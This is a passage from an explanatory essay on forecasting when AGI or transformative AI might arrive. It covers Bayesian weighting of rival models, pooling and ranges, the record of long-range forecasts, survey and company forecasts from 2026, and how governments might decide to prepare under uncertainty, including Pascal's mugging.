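| Transition, no sign yet | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| No transition, no sign yet | 90 | 931 | 1,021 |
| Chance of a transition if the sign is missing | 18% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

If the sign is missing, the fast model gives the transition an 18% chance and the slow model gives it 1.9%. The fast model gave only an 11% chance that the sign would be missing, while the slow model gave 95%, so the fast model's weight should fall from 50% to 10%. The combined estimate is then 38 in 1,059, or 3.6%. A simple average of the two estimates would give 10%, because it keeps the fast model's weight at 50%.

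The same mistake makes her estimate too low when the sign does appear. Averaging then gives 23%, but the right answer is 41%. Averaging also breaks the rule that her estimate before looking should equal the estimate she expects, on average, to have afterward. Before looking, she gives a transition a 21% chance, but the estimate she can expect to report afterward is 16% on average.

Davidson reweights his rival priors for AGI by how well each predicted the evidence, but this works only if each model's prediction was fixed before the evidence arrived. Someone who later adjusts a favourite model so that it would have predicted the sign's absence keeps that model from losing any weight. The opposite error is to drop a model because it forecast the sign poorly, when its forecast of the transition rests on something else.

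All of the models may also be wrong. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere distinguishes the probability a model gives from his own probability after considering whether the model is roughly correct. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, made a similar adjustment in August when forecasting the automation of programming. Its model gave a 70% chance of this happening by January 2030, and one of the group, Brendan Halstead, lowered this to 60% because the model seemed too confident. He would get the same figure by assuming a 75% chance that the model is right and a 30% chance of automation by that date if the model is wrong. His colleague Eli Lifland had made a larger correction to an earlier model, moving its median for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030,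 and he now thinks the later date looks better.

Doubt about the model should raise a very low estimate. If a model gives 0.4%, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 5%, the estimate should be about 0.9%. Anyone who reports a figure far below 1% is therefore claiming great confidence in both the model and the evidence.

### Pooling other people's forecasts

Someone with no model of her own can pool the probabilities of people who have one. Suppose three forecasters give 2%, 10% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 14%. She could instead convert the three to odds, take the geometric mean, and convert back, which gives 9%.

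One advantage of pooling the odds is that she can do it before or after the update and get the same answer. If all three forecasters halve their odds after a missing sign, the pooled odds also halve. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, since updating the 14% gives 7.5% and averaging the three updated figures gives 8.0%. The disadvantage of pooling the odds is that one overconfident forecaster can largely determine the result. If the lowest forecaster said 1 in 100,000 instead of 2%, the pooled figure would fall from 9% to 0.8%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 13%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if she thinks one of the three has the right model and can't tell which. Pooling the odds makes more sense if all three are reading the same evidence with some error.

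Averaging forecasts gives the wrong answer when the forecasters know different things. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, explain that simple averaging is enough if people disagree because of random error. If they hold different information, whoever combines their forecasts must work out how far each person has moved from the shared starting point. Suppose three people start from 10%, and each finds a warning sign missing, which halves the odds. Each reports 5.3%, so any average is also 5.3%. If they checked three different, independent signs, the odds should be halved three times, which gives 1.4%. If they all checked the same sign, 5.3% is correct. It therefore helps to ask each person which signs she checked before combining the forecasts.

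Pooling forecasts tends to improve accuracy. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the questions since settled, the median forecast was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual's, but did not beat a simple extension of current trends.

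A pooled estimate can hide a lasting disagreement. If half of a group says 1% and the other half says 25%, the mean is 13%, which nobody in the group believes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

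### Giving a range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think a single probability is too precise under deep uncertainty, and that people should state a range. A forecaster may give a 10% chance both to rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die and to a transition within ten years. She knows nothing she might read tomorrow will change the first figure, but a good paper could double or halve the second. She can convey this difference by giving the second as "10%, but somewhere from 2% to 30%."

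Ranges have problems too. Choosing the ends of a range takes as much judgment as choosing a single number, and there is no agreed way to score ranges. A very wide range can also make learning impossible. If a forecaster starts from "anywhere between 0 and 100%", no ordinary evidence will narrow the range, because it always includes priors so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely moves them. And if preparing is worthwhile when the chance is above 4%, a range of 0.4% to 28% leaves it unclear whether she should prepare. The most workable approach is probably to plan with one number and publish the range beside it, so that others can see how far new evidence might move her estimate.

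### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

There is hardly any track record for judging how much to trust such numbers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn little from them. Many are too vague to judge. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counts as reliable. Others are precise, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the actual figure was about 370). But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few studies included a simple baseline for comparison. Even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

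Tetlock and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly experts did in his early work, which is often cited as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. Muehlhauser also found the decline in accuracy smaller than he had assumed.

In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and that came due by 2022. Participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered forty questions about changing borders. The researchers measured error as the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

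| Subject | Share that changed in 25 years | Average error, specialists | Average error, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than other participants. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Error grew with the length of the forecast in both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders.

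A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that didn't. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, this was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. For borders only five years ahead, it was 86%. The subject of the forecast therefore mattered more than its time horizon.

This is modest support for long-range forecasts of technology when its drivers are visible. The three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and North Korea, all had programmes that outsiders already knew about. The evidence is also thin, since only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. The scale had no option between 0 and 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. None of the questions was about an unprecedented event.

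The 2022 tournament is closer to the subject, though less time has passed since it was held. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been settled, including four about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual results on those four an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The two groups had given even lower probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four surprises share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

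Forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost about $4 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about risks by 2100, so evidence doesn't yet support adopting the long-term forecasts of the people with the best short-term scores.

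AI systems may eventually produce a better forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. It is not known how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of question. A year earlier, AI did significantly worse when asked what would happen if some other event came first. Nobody can yet check AI forecasts for 2050.

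### The forecasts of 2026

Published forecasts, unlike the priors in the grid, already reflect the evidence. A reader who adopts a forecast and then lowers it because productivity is flat is counting the productivity figures twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in April and May gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

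Multiplying by the 80% to remove the condition gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On the experts' own figures, the chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

The wording of the question still shifts the forecasts by decades, as it did in 2017. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The respondents gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The gap has shrunk from 77 years to 56, but it is still longer than the time horizon of most of the forecasts. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

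The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower, an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August the forecasts had moved slightly earlier, and the group stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

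Its simplest method starts from Kokotajlo's guesses that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

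Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that methods based on speed-up, company revenue and METR's time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unintentionally chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs independently.

Metaculus publishes dates for two other definitions. The easier one includes a conversation test, a mathematics exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one includes assembling a model car.

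| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Spring 2026 | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | Even chance by 2042 |
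| Metaculus, harder question | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, easier question | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |

Company leaders give even earlier dates. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a series of scientific results. This multiplies his odds by about 1.9, so he must have thought those results were nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't.

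Recent scores somewhat favour the forecasts of an earlier transition. In late 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that its median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so the new model's five was a smaller advance than it looked. But the experts' forecasts seemed too low again in spring 2026. They expected that by December the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that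 managed 3.1 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If that ratio held for Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though a correction based on six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

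This evidence doesn't show how many years to subtract from the experts' date of 2050, because their definition requires breadth, a low price and general agreement, and programming tests measure none of these. A forecaster who based her date on slow progress in such tests should move it earlier, but one who based it on slow adoption has less reason to.

### Acting before the signs appear

To decide whether to prepare, a government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, takes four years, and would prevent $50 billion of damage if completed before the transition. Suppose also that the expected sign is missing and the chance of a transition within ten years is 5.3%, the middle figure in the grid.

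In 40 of the 53 futures, the transition comes late enough for a programme started today to prevent the damage, but the sign would appear at least four years ahead in only 15 of those 40. Starting today therefore prevents the damage in 25 more futures than waiting for the sign, which is worth $1.25 billion on average. Waiting saves money because the government would pay only if the sign appeared. If it appeared in 90 futures, 50 of them false alarms, the average saving would be $0.91 billion, so it would be better to start today.

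If the programme took one year instead of four, starting today would be in time in 50 futures, and the sign would give enough notice in 35 of them. Starting today would gain only $0.75 billion, so waiting would be better. The choice depends on how often the sign comes early enough to finish preparing.

In the four-year case, starting today is better than waiting if the ten-year chance is above about 3.9%. Five of the nine estimates in the grid are higher than that and four are lower. Someone who can't choose among the nine may be better off looking for another plan.

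Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for such situations around 2000, and water agencies in the American West have since used it. Planners test each plan across many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in almost every future to one that does best in the most likely future.

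Suppose the government could spend $0.1 billion today on designs and permits, so that the programme itself would take only one year once the sign appeared. The table shows each plan's average gain in billions of dollars at the lowest, middle and highest estimates in the grid, assuming the timing of transitions and signs stays in the same proportions. The last column shows the largest amount by which each plan falls short of the best plan at the same probability.

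| Plan | 0.4% | 5.3% | 28% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the sign, then start | 0.00 | 0.66 | 3.71 | 5.85 |
| Start today | −0.85 | 1.00 | 9.57 | 0.85 |
| Design today, build when the sign appears | −0.02 | 1.56 | 8.90 | 0.67 |

Designing today is the best choice when the probability is in the middle of the range and close to the best at both ends, so people who would never agree on the probability could still agree on the plan. The method still requires judgment, since someone has to choose which futures to test, and a plan may look robust only because nobody thought of the future in which it fails. It also needs a cheap first step, which not every problem has.

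Sempere has a similar preference because he doubts forecasts that span decades. He favours measures such as bunkers, which would help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones.

Other people would rather wait until experts agree. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, replies that there is no established field for studying when transformative AI will come, so an expert consensus might take decades to form. He argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a serious mistake to wait for the field to mature before cutting emissions. He accepts that people who act earlier risk deluding themselves. His argument is strongest for steps that need few resources and can be reversed, such as the designs in the table, and weaker for measures that would do lasting harm if the transition never came.

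### When small probabilities seem to justify anything

The same arithmetic can give absurd results when the stakes are large enough. If the transition threatened $50 trillion of damage instead of $50 billion, starting today would be better than waiting at any chance above about 1 in 25,000. Even the lowest estimate in the grid is a hundred times higher than that. No missing sign could then change the decision, so estimating detection probabilities would be pointless.

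Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however unlikely his victim thinks he is to return with it. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, but they disagree about what.

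Part of the answer is that the calculation usually leaves things out. A government that spends a billion dollars preparing for one unlikely catastrophe can't spend it on another, and many catastrophes have a chance of 1 in 25,000. The preparation may also fail or do harm. If a programme has a 50% chance of preventing the damage and a 45% chance of causing as much, its expected benefit is a twentieth of that of a programme sure to work. And a tiny probability is mostly a guess about whether the model is wrong, so a forecaster can't tell 1 in 25,000 from 1 in 250,000.

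The probability may also be too high because of who makes the arguments. Sempere suspects that people who find the case for danger from AI convincing spend years developing it, while those who find it silly do something else. The published arguments would then look one-sided even if the case were weak. He treats this as a reason to distrust near-certainty but doesn't dismiss the subject, and he still puts the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 40%.

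These objections have much less force against a probability of several per cent. People insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. A forecaster can check whether her estimate affects the decision by dividing it by ten and repeating the calculation. With $50 billion at stake, cutting 5.3% to 0.5% makes waiting better than starting today. With $50 trillion at stake, the same cut doesn't change the decision, and she should focus on finding out whether the programme would work.
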